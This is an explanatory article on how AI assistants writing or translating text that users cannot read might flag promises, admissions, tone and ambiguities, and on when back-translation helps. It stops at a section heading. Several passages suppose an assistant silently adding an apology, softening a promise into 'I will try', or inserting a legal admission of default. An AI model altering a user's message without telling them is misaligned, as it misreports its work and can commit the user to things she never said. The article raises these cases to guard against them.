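# How AI assistants should flag what they write or say for users who cannot check it

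## People who cannot read what is sent in their name

AI assistants such as ChatGPT write letters, emails and text messages for people in languages those people do not know. Some also speak for a person on the phone, or turn a plain request into legal, medical or technical wording. The person who asked sends the result and is responsible for it, but cannot tell whether it is right. An assistant can reduce the risk of sending something wrong by marking doubtful phrases, explaining in the person's own language what the foreign text means, or suggesting that someone bilingual look at it first. Researchers in machine translation and human-computer interaction have run a fair number of experiments on whether such warnings lead people to better decisions.

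A tenant in Germany who reads no German might type to her assistant, in her own language: "Write to my landlord. My wages are late this month. I will transfer the full rent by 15 October. Please don't charge me a late fee." The assistant writes a short, polite letter in German. She recognises the landlord's name, her own name and the date, and she sends it. The landlord sees only the letter, so if it contains a promise she did not make, he will reasonably hold her to it.

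The tenant is the *user*, the person the assistant acts for. The assistant is an *intermediary* because it writes to someone else on her behalf, and the landlord is the *recipient*. Her letter is an *outbound* translation because it goes from her language into one she cannot read. When the assistant translates the landlord's German reply into her language, that is *inbound* translation. She can read an inbound translation and may notice if it makes no sense, but when the translation is outbound, she can read only what she wrote herself.

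Translation specialists assess *adequacy*, whether the meaning survives, and *fluency*, whether the result reads naturally. A correct version of the tenant's promise would be "Ich überweise die volle Miete bis zum 15. Oktober". If the assistant writes "Ich mache Überweisung von volle Miete bis 15. Oktober" instead, no native speaker would put it that way, but the landlord understands it, and the worst outcome is some embarrassment. If the assistant writes "ab dem 15. Oktober" instead of "bis zum 15. Oktober", the German is flawless, but it means that she will transfer the full rent *from* 15 October, so the landlord no longer has a day by which to expect his money. That is a *critical error*, one that changes the meaning in a way that could harm the user or the recipient. A *flag* is anything the assistant shows or says to warn her about a part of the letter.

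Translation systems have made mistakes of this sort. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) recount two cases in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*. In the first, a test, Google Translate put emergency department instructions into Chinese. Most of the output was acceptable, but an instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient had spoken to a kidney doctor became an instruction to keep taking it. A Chinese reader would have had no reason to doubt the sentence. In the second, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook in 2017. The site's translation system turned this into "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

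### How common this is

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found writing among the three most common topics. Translation, which it counted as a kind of writing, made up about 4.5% of all messages.

In some groups the share is higher. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest single topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) covers 37,845 conversations, and translation was the most frequent specific use, at 9.06%. Neither sample is nationally representative. The first consists of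 online gig workers who sold access to their chat histories, and the second of people who got a free chatbot in exchange for letting researchers keep the logs.

These counts include inbound translation, outbound translation and translation by people who read both languages, so they overstate how many users are in the tenant's position. They may also miss some who are, because a request for "an email to my landlord in German" could easily be counted as personal writing. In Australia, conversations about translation averaged 1.35 turns, so in about two thirds of them or more, the user made one request, got one answer and asked nothing further.

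*When Technologies Are Not Enough* (2025) reports interviews with immigrant domestic workers in the United States who use translation apps to communicate with their clients. One worker, who speaks no English, said she puts everything in messages because that way "I can calmly use the translator". Others also used the apps during phone calls. Some clients who speak no Spanish left written instructions in Spanish, which the workers thought an app had produced, so in those homes both sides may have been sending text they could not read. One interviewee still could not communicate properly in English after more than 30 years in the country.

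### Why "check the output" fails

Chatbots commonly display a line telling people to check the answer. This is sensible advice for someone who asked for a recipe or code, because common sense or a trial run will catch many mistakes. The tenant can check only that the letter contains "15" and "Oktober", and both the correct letter and the one with the critical error contain those.

Deng and colleagues point out that research on trust in machine learning has mostly dealt with systems whose users have at least some general knowledge of the subject. Users of translation often cannot understand the output at all. One of the 20 American clinicians they interviewed, an obstetric surgeon, used Google Translate only for Spanish because that was the only language in which the surgeon could tell whether the output was correct. That rule is sound for a surgeon who can fall back on a telephone interpreter,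 but it does not help the tenant, who needs a letter in a language she cannot judge. The clinicians had also heard the standard advice to use such tools with caution. Deng and colleagues call that guidance vague and doubt that it tells clinicians how to be careful in practice.

The problem remains as translation systems improve, and in one respect it gets worse. Modern systems are especially good at producing fluent text, even when it gets the meaning wrong, and earlier research suggests that fluent but inadequate translations do little to reduce people's trust. A user who has sent thirty good letters will trust the thirty-first. She may also trust the system in a language it handles much less well, without knowing that there is a difference.

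### The museum study

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how people behave when they cannot judge a translation. The researchers ran it at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, and kept the answers of 452 visitors, of whom 63 knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 had a high level. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, the visitor saw a Spanish message with an English translation and rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic. The visitor then picked which of two pictures matched the message, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and learned whether the choice was right.

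The first and last translations were sound. The two in between contained errors, and each visitor met only one type:

- Fluency errors that did not affect the choice of picture. In one, a string instrument became "a bristle instrument".
- Adequacy errors that did not affect the choice either.
- Adequacy errors that pointed to the wrong picture. In one, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The message described a floor covered in lettering, but the English fitted a wall of sticky notes better.

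Visitors with a high level of Spanish detected all three types of error. Those with some Spanish marked down the fluency errors but missed both kinds of adequacy error. Those with no Spanish did not rate any of the flawed translations significantly lower than the sound ones, even when the flaw was a fluency error such as "bristle instrument". Native English speakers had been able to spot the fluency errors from the English alone when the researchers tried out their material.

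The 63 people without Spanish were split across three types of error, so only about 21 saw each type, and a group that small could hide a modest ability to notice errors. But the other results also suggest that people without Spanish don't notice them. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but the type of error made no significant difference to how confident people were in their choice.

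Xiao and colleagues argue that visitors who knew no Spanish relied on the translation because they had no strategy for assessing it and no alternative, rather than because they trusted the machine too much. Confidence rose with knowledge of Spanish, which fits that explanation. So does the finding that visitors who met misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish. They were trying to check the translation, but comparing didn't help those who knew too little Spanish. If this explanation is right, a general notice that the translation may contain mistakes does little for such users, because they have no way to act on the doubt.

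The stakes were low, and people who volunteer for a language experiment in a museum may read more carefully than most. The study also tested only inbound translation, and an outbound user has even less chance of spotting an error. The visitors could read the English, so they could have noticed a strange phrase, even if those without Spanish did not. The tenant's strange phrase would be in German, which she cannot read. The visitors also found out at once when they had chosen wrongly, and this slightly affected their willingness to use the translator again, which averaged 2.90 on a five-point scale after misleading errors and 3.00 after adequacy errors without consequences. The tenant gets no such feedback, and if she is charged a late fee three weeks later, she might never connect it with a wrong preposition in the translation.

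She does have an advantage over the visitors because she knows exactly what the letter should mean. Several of the aids for outbound users depend on this knowledge, including translating the text back into the user's language.

### Scoring the decision to send

The tenant has to either send the letter or hold it until someone who reads German has looked at it. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested a similar choice with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations. For each translation, they decided whether it was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person's review first, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They decided once without help and once with an aid.

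*Decision accuracy* is the share of such decisions that match the judgement of people who read both languages. The five bilingual annotators in this experiment agreed only moderately over 40 translations, and the researchers kept 20 on which agreement was high, ten safe and ten in need of review. Real letters will include more borderline cases. Because the test set was evenly split, a participant who sent everything would score 50%. If 95 letters in 100 were fine, sending everything would score 95% while letting through every bad letter.

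It therefore helps to know whether people trust an assistant too much or too little. *Over-reliance* is accepting output or advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring output or advice that is right. The tenant over-relies on the assistant if she sends the letter with "ab dem" in it. She under-relies on it if she holds back a correct letter and misses her chance to explain the delay. She can also over-rely on a flag by believing a false alarm, or under-rely on it by dismissing a true one.

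Ki and colleagues measure over-reliance and under-reliance by whether people change their decisions after seeing the aid. They count a switch from a correct decision to an incorrect one as over-reliance, and a failure to switch from an incorrect decision to a correct one as under-reliance. This is easy to count, but it does not quite match the general definitions. Suppose the tenant means to send a bad letter, an aid wrongly assures her that it is fine, and she sends it. Ki and colleagues would count this as under-reliance, even though she followed bad advice.

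Neither accuracy nor switching captures how sure people were, and a confident mistake is the more dangerous kind, because someone who hesitates may still ask a friend. *Confidence-weighted accuracy* takes this into account. Each decision earns +c/5 if it is right and −c/5 if it is wrong, where c is the stated confidence from 1 to 5, and the score is the average over all N decisions:

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{c_i}{5}, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if decision } i \text{ is right} \\ -1 & \text{if decision } i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

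If the tenant is right about the first letter with confidence 5, she scores +1. If she is then wrong about the second with confidence 4, she scores −0.8, and her average is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. If she had been wrong with confidence 1 instead, her average would have been (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. Her decision accuracy is 50% either way. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and random guessing averages zero. Two of the groups in the experiment averaged 0.156 and 0.282 before they saw any aid.

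Ki and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of accurate decisions with well-calibrated confidence. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right, and the formula is a weak measure of it. A user who is right with probability p and always states confidence c can expect a score of (2p − 1) × c/5, which grows with c whenever p is above one half. Someone who is right 60% of the time expects 0.04 if she always answers 1 and 0.2 if she always answers 5, so she scores higher by claiming complete certainty even though she is wrong four times in ten. The formula also applies the same penalty to both kinds of mistake. For the tenant, holding a good letter might mean a day's delay and asking a German-speaking friend for a favour, while sending a bad one could put her in dispute with her landlord.

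## Choosing what to tell the user

An assistant could comment on almost every word of the tenant's letter, but she would stop reading long before the end. It has to pick out the places where the German wording could commit her to something she didn't intend, or where she would have wanted to decide for herself.

### What may need a flag

Commitments and admissions matter most because the landlord can hold her to them. "I will transfer the full rent by 15 October" is a promise, so the assistant should restate it in her own language even when it is sure of the German. Admissions are easier to add by accident. She wrote only that her wages are late. If the assistant adds "Ich bin mit der Miete im Verzug" ("I am in default with the rent"), she has made an admission to her landlord using "Verzug", a term with legal consequences.

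Names, dates, amounts and negations are short, and a mistake in one of them usually leaves a sentence that still reads well. A tenant who writes "Bitte berechnen Sie mir keine Mahngebühr" is asking her landlord not to charge a fee. Without the k, "keine" becomes "eine", and she is asking him to charge one. The user may also make such a mistake in her own request to the assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who forgets a "not". OpenAI tells the model to lean towards asking the user before it does anything with serious consequences.

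An assistant may also add, leave out or soften something. It might open the tenant's letter with an apology, drop the request about the fee because it sounds pushy, or write "Ich werde versuchen" ("I will try") before the promise to pay. Any of these changes might make the letter more pleasant, but she can't see them. Usually the assistant should not make the change, and then it has nothing to flag.

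In her request, "by 15 October" could mean that she will order the transfer by then or that the money will have arrived. "Ich überweise die volle Miete bis zum 15. Oktober" is about as ambiguous. If the assistant instead writes "Die Miete ist bis zum 15. Oktober auf Ihrem Konto", it has guessed that she is promising the rent will be in his account by that date. She could then break the promise by a day without knowing that she made it.

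Some guesses are unavoidable because the language forces a choice. German has a familiar "you" (du) and a formal one (Sie), and "don't charge me" needs one or the other unless the assistant rewrites the sentence. The usual formal greeting depends on whether the landlord is a man or a woman, and the word for "tenant" is "Mieter" or "Mieterin" depending on the tenant's own gender. If her language makes none of these distinctions, she won't think to give the assistant this information.

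"Late fee" has no exact German equivalent. The closest common term, "Mahngebühr", is a fee for sending a payment reminder, and a landlord who agrees to waive it could still ask for interest on the late rent. A translation in brackets would hide that difference, so the user needs a sentence explaining what the landlord will take the word to mean.

An experiment with English slang gives some support for explaining how people use a word. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Ki, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 234 non-native speakers of English one of five kinds of help with new slang terms: an AI-written definition, an AI paraphrase, an AI explanation of meaning and usage, a dictionary page, or no help. Participants then used each term in a message to an imaginary friend. Native speakers rated the messages from the explanation group higher on every dimension than those from the group without help.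 Participants also tended to think more highly of their messages than the native speakers did, so the tenant's telling the assistant that she understands "Mahngebühr" is weak evidence that she does. But the participants already knew English, and the explanations averaged 95 words per term, much longer than a flag on a three-sentence letter can be.

Once the landlord answers, the user also needs to know what he said. If he writes "Einverstanden, aber nur dieses eine Mal" ("Agreed, but only this once"), "He agrees" is a fair summary, but it leaves out the limit, and she may count on the same arrangement next month. If the assistant replies on her behalf, she also needs to know what it told him.

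### When a flag is worth the interruption

Nobody would want all of this at once. A simple rule is to flag a part of the letter when

$$p \times H > C$$

where p is the chance that there is a problem, H is the harm that a flag would avert, and C is the cost of interrupting the user. H is smaller than the harm the problem would do, because the user may ignore the flag or misunderstand it. If L is the loss when the problem goes out unnoticed and a is the chance that the flag leads her to prevent it, then H = a × L.

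The numbers below are invented. They compare the greeting, whose formal style the landlord might find cold, with a clause in which the tenant admits that she is in default.

| | Greeting | Clause admitting default |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a problem (p) | 4% | 10% |
| Loss if it goes out (L) | €5 | €300 |
| Chance that a flag prevents it (a) | 50% | 50% |
| Harm averted (H = a × L) | €2.50 | €150 |
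| Expected benefit (p × H) | €0.10 | €15 |
| Cost of interrupting (C) | €0.50 | €0.50 |
| Flag it? | No | Yes |

A flag is worthwhile when the chance of a problem is greater than C divided by H. That threshold is 20% for the greeting and one in 300 for the admission, so the assistant should mention the clause containing the admission even if it is 99% sure that she would accept it. An assistant that flagged only what it was unsure about would mistakenly prioritize a greeting it had some doubts about over an admission it had translated with confidence.

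The cost of interrupting also rises with the number of flags. Suppose five trivial remarks about style reduce the chance that she acts on the important flag from 50% to 40%. That costs her 10% × €300 × 0.1, or €3. This is 60 cents per remark, more than the 50 cents it cost her to read each one. OpenAI gives a similar reason for limiting confirmations of trivial actions, which could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". False alarms also add to C, because she may hold back a good letter and be harmed by the delay.

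The rule is hard to apply because the assistant may estimate p poorly, and L depends on things it probably doesn't know, such as whether the landlord has already sent her a warning. L should also include the landlord's losses, since he may be counting on the rent to make a payment of his own. A builder would probably do best to have the assistant always restate promises, admissions, amounts, dates and negations, and use the formula for everything else. In those five cases, L is high enough that even a very small p justifies a line. For some documents no flag is enough, and in some settings the law requires a qualified human translator.

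### Asking first

Sometimes the assistant can avoid the problem by asking a question before it writes. Suppose the tenant has given only the landlord's surname, Wagner, and the assistant has to choose between "Sehr geehrter Herr Wagner" and "Sehr geehrte Frau Wagner". It can ask her, or it can guess and flag the guess. Asking costs her A, the nuisance of answering. Guessing and flagging costs

$$F + q\,[(1-m)R + mL]$$

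where F is the cost of reading the flag, q is the chance that the guess is wrong, m is the chance that she overlooks the flag, R is the cost of redoing the letter, and L is again the loss if the mistake goes out.

With more invented numbers, let A be €1, F €0.50, R €1, m 50% and L €5. If the assistant has no idea whether Wagner is a man or a woman, q is 50%, and a flagged guess costs €0.50 + 0.5 × €3, or €2. Asking costs only €1, and the assistant can also avoid the question by writing "Guten Tag", which works for anyone. For du or Sie in a letter to a landlord, q might be 4%. A flagged guess then costs €0.62, which is less than asking, but an unflagged guess costs only 4% of €5, or €0.20, so the assistant should write "Sie" without mentioning it.

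The assistant has much more reason to ask when it will send the letter itself. OpenAI lists sending emails among the side effects that a model should control, along with spending money and deleting files. Once the email has gone, a flag can only alert her to a mistake she now has to repair. If she typed "Please charge me a late fee", the assistant should ask whether she left out a "not", which she can answer without knowing any German.

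Stopping to ask is less attractive when the tenant will send the letter herself. Most translation conversations in the Australian sample ended after one answer, so many users seem to expect a finished text straight away. OpenAI told its models to handle unclear requests with "a robust answer or a safe guess", to state their assumptions, and to ask questions where appropriate. For the tenant, the assistant could write a draft with one question above it. The question should come first because she may copy the German text and leave without reading further.

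### What interpreters' codes require

Professional interpreters have long worked with people who cannot check their work. In the United States, the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care published its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* in 2005. Under these standards, interpreters translate every remark, even one that seems irrelevant or rude, without adding, omitting or substituting anything. They also keep the speaker's tone and correct their own mistakes. If they need to step in, for example to ask what a word means, they tell both sides that they are speaking for themselves.

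Most of this carries over to the letter. Adding an apology is an addition, and changing "I will" to "I will try" is a substitution. The duty to correct mistakes implies a flag that is easy to forget. If the assistant notices, while translating the landlord's reply, that last week's letter contained the mistake "ab dem 15. Oktober", it should tell her at once and offer to write a correction.

An interpreter's duty to be open with both sides is harder to apply to an AI assistant. A patient and a doctor can both see the interpreter, but the landlord may not know that the tenant didn't write the German herself. The tenant could add a closing line saying that she used an AI translator and inviting him to ask about anything unclear. He would then have a reason to check an odd sentence before relying on it. The line would also reveal that she doesn't read German, and some landlords might treat her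 worse for that. The assistant can suggest the line, but she should decide whether to include it.

### What AI developers have published

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and organises the guidance around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises. To be honest and transparent, a model has to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. Care includes attending to "the circumstances of those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms.

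A model that adds an unrequested apology without telling the user is not being truthful about what it did. The landlord is clearly among those affected. But following social norms can make a message more polite and less faithful to the user's words. For example, a model that knows how Germans write to their landlords might soften a blunt request.

The blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI on a similar conflict, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model "can surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as "a decision the ...". So if the tenant dictates a furious letter, the assistant should tell her how the landlord is likely to take it. If she still wants the letter, the assistant should make the German as furious as what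 she dictated.

*Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". The constitution's standards for good professional work include being careful even when nobody will check, being honest about what one did and didn't do, and not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the person one works for. The first standard fits the tenant's case very well, and the last protects the landlord.

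None of these provisions deals specifically with a user who cannot read what the model wrote. A model can follow the advice to confirm before it sends an email by showing the tenant the German text and asking "Shall I send this?", but if she says yes, she confirms only that she wants some letter sent. Before she confirms, the model has to tell her in her own language what the letter commits her to.

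The revision also changed who can override this protection. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI made controlling side effects a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers can override. Mowshowitz reports that it is now a user-level principle. Under the 2025 hierarchy, which he describes as fundamentally unchanged, both users and developers can explicitly override such principles. The maker of a messaging app could therefore instruct the model to send translations without pausing. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although the AI model he consulted found no practical difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases. That complaint could apply to the angry email example, because the email's author can at least reread it.

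Interpreters' codes are much more specific than either company's document about what counts as a faithful message. The companies' documents are more useful on when to ask and how far to go in advising the user. A builder who wants rules for flags will need both.

### Neutral channel or active clarifier

Interpreters disagree about how much they should explain. On one view, an interpreter is a neutral channel. The National Center for State Courts' 1995 model code for American court interpreters requires a complete and accurate rendering "without explanation". The case for this is strongest in court, because a witness's exact words are evidence, and an interpreter who clarifies a vague answer may change it in a way that nobody else in the room can detect.

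On the other view, interpreters take an active part in the conversation whether they admit it or not. The linguist Cecilia Wadensjö argued this in *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998) from recordings of interpreted encounters. The interpreters she studied translated what people said, but they also asked for clarification and influenced who spoke when. If two people misunderstand each other, the interpreter may be the only one who can tell, and translating every sentence faithfully will not clear it up.

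An assistant built on the neutral view would flag only differences between the tenant's words and the German, such as an added apology, a forced choice or a term that doesn't quite match. It would not comment on whether the promise was wise. On the active view, the assistant should also tell her that waiving a "Mahngebühr" may not cover interest, or that a German landlord might expect her to say which month's rent she means.

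Much of this disagreement goes away for a written letter. The main objection to explaining is that the interpreter changes the message or holds a private conversation while the other person waits. The assistant can keep the letter faithful and explain it to the user in a separate note without making the landlord wait, but on a live call every explanation delays him.

The neutral view is still partly right, even for written text. The tenant can't check the advice either. If the assistant tells her that Germans find her request rude, she will probably change it, and if the advice is wrong, she will have given up something she wanted to say. The assistant should therefore set a higher bar for giving advice about the recipient's culture than for reporting its own changes, because it knows what it changed but can only estimate what Mr Wagner will think.

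### Tone

Tone is hard to flag because there may be no single wrong word to point to. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, tested what people do with a draft whose tone doesn't match their own habits. They analysed emails from 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who wrote in their native languages to an imaginary boss to ask for a favour, disagree with a decision or refuse a task. Each participant wrote one email without AI, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft, and could edit or ignore the drafts. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and polite request forms, per 100 words.

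Without AI, the Japanese participants used more of these markers than the Americans. With the direct draft, their emails had 3.70 fewer markers per 100 words than those they wrote alone. With the apologetic draft, the average changed by only 0.23. The Americans' emails gained 4.90 markers per 100 words with the apologetic draft and changed by 0.53 with the direct one. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft in every condition.

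That last figure explains much of the rest, because an email that takes nine tenths of its text from a draft will have the draft's tone. The change will be largest when the draft differs most from what the person would have written. Ordinary use would probably produce smaller shifts, since the researchers chose the pairs of drafts that differed most and analysed only people who asked for a draft both times, which left out about a third of the Americans.

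Still, people who could read every word kept much of a draft that didn't sound like them, even though the software asked whether they were sure they wanted to send the email to their boss. They may not have noticed the tone, or they may have noticed and not cared, particularly as no real boss would read it. Sakai and colleagues leave this open, so the experiment does not establish that people miss changes in tone. The tenant's position is clearer because she cannot notice the tone of a German letter.

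She can't assume that an assistant will write in a neutral tone by default, either. In the candidate drafts for the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 7.33 markers per 100 words and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.27. Drafts from Japanese prompts averaged 10.48, compared with 7.75 for English ones. So the tenant's letter might be more or less apologetic depending on which assistant she uses, and perhaps on the language she types in. Sakai and colleagues suggest that writing tools could flag differences in style. For a short letter, a few words on how formal it is and whether it apologises would be enough.

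### A flag for the tenant's letter

Suppose the tenant has told the assistant that her landlord is a man called Wagner. It writes:

> Sehr geehrter Herr Wagner,
>
> ich bekomme meinen Lohn diesen Monat verspätet. Ich überweise die volle Miete bis zum 15. Oktober. Bitte berechnen Sie mir keine Mahngebühr.
>
> Mit freundlichen Grüßen

The formal "Sie" is very likely right, so the assistant doesn't raise it. The promise and the fee are worth her time. Above the German text, in her own language, she reads:

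> In this letter you promise Mr Wagner that you will transfer the full rent by 15 October. He can hold you to that date, so a later one would be safer if your wages might not arrive in time. You also ask him not to charge a "Mahngebühr", a fee for sending a payment reminder. It is the closest common German term to "late fee", but he could still ask for interest on the late rent. I can add a request to waive that too if you want. The tone is polite and formal. I have not added an apology, and I have not sent the letter.

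## Translating the text back into the user's language

The tenant cannot read the German letter the assistant wrote for her, but she can use a translation system to turn it back into her language and compare the result with what she asked for. This is called *back-translation*, and anyone can do it with a free translation website. Researchers also call the translation into German and back a round trip.

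Suppose a user who knows English but no German asks an assistant for a German letter saying she will transfer the full rent by 15 October. The letter contains the critical error "ab dem 15. Oktober". A faithful back-translation reads "I will transfer the full rent from 15 October", so she notices that "by" has become "from" and asks the assistant to fix it.

### Four possible outcomes

It doesn't always go so well, because the return trip can add mistakes of its own or cover up earlier ones.

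| | Back-translation matches her request | Back-translation differs |
|---|---|---|
| German is right | Good translation confirmed | False alarm |
| German is wrong | Error hidden | Error revealed |

The tenant can tell which column she is in, but not which row.

Translating a text back can raise a false alarm by making a good translation look bad. In an example from *Behind the Scenes in an Interactive Speech Translation System* (Seligman and Dillinger, 2014), a user says "bank", meaning the kind that holds money, and the system correctly translates it as the Spanish "banco". But "banco" also means "bench", so the word may come back as "bench". The same problem can affect whole sentences. In *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005), a free online system translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, then returned it as "Selections this connection in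 order to watch our Home Page".

Errors that the back-translation hides are more dangerous. If the tenant writes "I will eventually pay", a system may produce "Ich werde eventuell zahlen". "Eventuell" looks like "eventually" but means "possibly", so the landlord reads that she may pay. The system can make the same mistake when translating back and return "I will eventually pay", so she sees her own sentence and sends the letter. Somers found a similar case with "tit for tat", which became meaningless Portuguese but came back as "tit for tat".

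Even a flawless back-translation can hide some problems. If the letter addresses Mr Wagner with the informal "du" instead of the formal "Sie", the English is "you" either way. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) lists inappropriate formality, awkward phrasing and missing cultural nuance among the faults that can vanish on the return trip. The assistant has to describe such problems in a separate note, because the back-translation won't show them.

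### How much a match or a mismatch tells her

The value of the check depends on how often each outcome occurs. Suppose that 10% of sentences are wrong, that back-translation reveals 80% of the wrong ones, and that it raises a false alarm for 15% of the right ones. These numbers are invented. For 1,000 sentences they give:

| | Matches | Differs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German is right | 765 | 135 | 900 |
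| German is wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

If a sentence comes back different, the chance that the German is wrong is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.080}{0.215} \approx 37\%$$

so most mismatches are false alarms. If the sentence comes back clean, the chance of an error is 20 in 785, or about 2.5%. That is a quarter of the original risk, and for one sentence it may be good enough.

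It looks worse for a long letter. Two sentences in every hundred are wrong and come back clean, so the chance that a 20-sentence letter contains at least one hidden error is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

if errors occur independently of each other. Without any check, the chance of at least one error would be 88%. Back-translation therefore helps a great deal, provided that the tenant spots every mismatch and gets every real error fixed, but one letter in three still goes out with a mistake that she had no chance of seeing. She also has to deal with about four mismatches per letter, of which fewer than two are real.

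Better translation reduces the hidden errors but makes the alarms less informative. If only 1% of sentences are wrong and the other two rates stay the same, the chance of a hidden error in the 20-sentence letter falls to 4%. But she still gets about three false alarms per letter, and only one alarm in 20 points to a real error, so many people would stop reading them.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports a test of back-translation on Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The researchers translated 3,000 English versions back into Pali and compared them automatically with the originals. The worst-matching fifth contained 67.1% of the major errors, but only 23.2% of the translations in that fifth had one. These figures imply that about 2.8% of the remaining translations also had a major error. The researchers had deliberately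 filled the sample with risky passages, so these rates would be lower in ordinary text. A cheaper method, which scored translations by how unfamiliar the Pali was and how far each translation differed from others of the same passage, did slightly better and caught mostly the same errors.

### Converser: carrying the meaning back

Converser for Healthcare, a program that translated speech between English and Spanish, was an early attempt to reduce false alarms. Its makers, Seligman and Dillinger, argued that back-translation misleads people because it is normally done independently of the first translation. Converser's dictionary gave each meaning of a word its own identification number. When the program translated "bank" as "banco", it stored the number for the financial meaning and used it again when translating back, so "banco" could not become "bench".

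This did not solve the opposite problem. If the program had picked the wrong meaning of "bank", the word could still come back as "bank", and the user would not notice the mistake. Seligman and Dillinger first tried making the program avoid the user's words when translating back, but whole sentences often came out wordy or unnatural. A list of synonyms for each word worked better. In their example, a user says "This is a cool program" and gets "Éste es un programa frío", which comes back as "This is a cold program". The list beside "cool" shows "cold, fresh, chilly". The user opens a menu of other meanings and picks "great, fun, tremendous", and the program translates the sentence again with "estupendo".

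Checking each translation takes time, which a nurse with a patient waiting may not have. Version 4.0 let users switch between checking each translation before the program spoke it and letting the program speak at once. In the fast mode, the back-translation still appeared in the written transcript, so a user could notice a mistake a moment later and rephrase.

The earlier version, in which checking was compulsory, was piloted at a Kaiser Permanente medical centre in San Francisco. Seligman and Dillinger report that of 61 users surveyed, both staff and patients, 90% judged the translation accurate but only 57% found the system easy to use. Their later slides, *Adjusting Interaction Levels in a Speech Translation System for Healthcare* (Seligman and Dillinger, 2015), give 61 as the number of interactions and add that only 72% answered the question about ease of use, so about 25 people found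 it easy. Compulsory checking was probably only part of the trouble, since users also complained about crowded screens, small type and slow responses. Most people preferred an interpreter in the room.

These figures come from the system's makers, who attribute the survey to an independent third party, but the full results appeared only in confidential reports. The figures also don't measure how many wrong translations the users caught. A patient who calls the system accurate may be right, or may have missed the errors.

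A language model has no dictionary of numbered meanings, so a builder cannot copy the design directly. An assistant could list synonyms for "Mahngebühr", but it would be writing a new explanation of the word, with no record of the meaning it was translating when it wrote the letter. The synonyms might be right even if the German word was a poor choice.

### Somers's objection

The linguist Harold Somers made the strongest case against back-translation. In 2005, many websites recommended back-translation as a way to judge free translation systems. Specialists thought this was bad advice, but according to Somers, nobody had published figures to show it.

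Somers tested round-trip translation and concluded that it was good for "absolutely nothing". He used five free systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each, then translated the results back. He scored both directions with BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference text. If the round trip were a good guide, systems that scored well on the outward translation would also score well on the return. The correlation was −0.04, or practically no relationship. A second measure gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers considered too weak to be useful. In another experiment, he could not use the round trip to tell easy texts, such as weather forecasts and *Goldilocks*, from harder ones.

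One reason was that when those systems could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, and translating it back the same way recovered much of the original vocabulary. The matching words raised the BLEU score even when the sentence was nonsense. One of Somers's high-scoring examples begins "Everyone of which here delighted become us", which no tenant would accept as a match for her letter. Somers recognised this weakness and wanted to repeat the experiments with human readers.

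Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, replaced word matching with measures of similarity in meaning. Scores on these measures had correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 with human ratings, whichever of three commercial systems translated the text back. But these correlations were for whole translation systems, with each system's scores averaged over many sentences. For single sentences the relationship remained weak, according to the review of earlier work in Oksanen's *INVAR-Agri* (2026).

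Both results can be true. Over thousands of sentences, false alarms and hidden errors partly cancel out, so the better system still scores higher, which helps a company choose a translation system. The tenant has only one letter, so nothing cancels out, and Somers's "tit for tat" example is still a fair warning to her.

### Why the back-translator should not know the original

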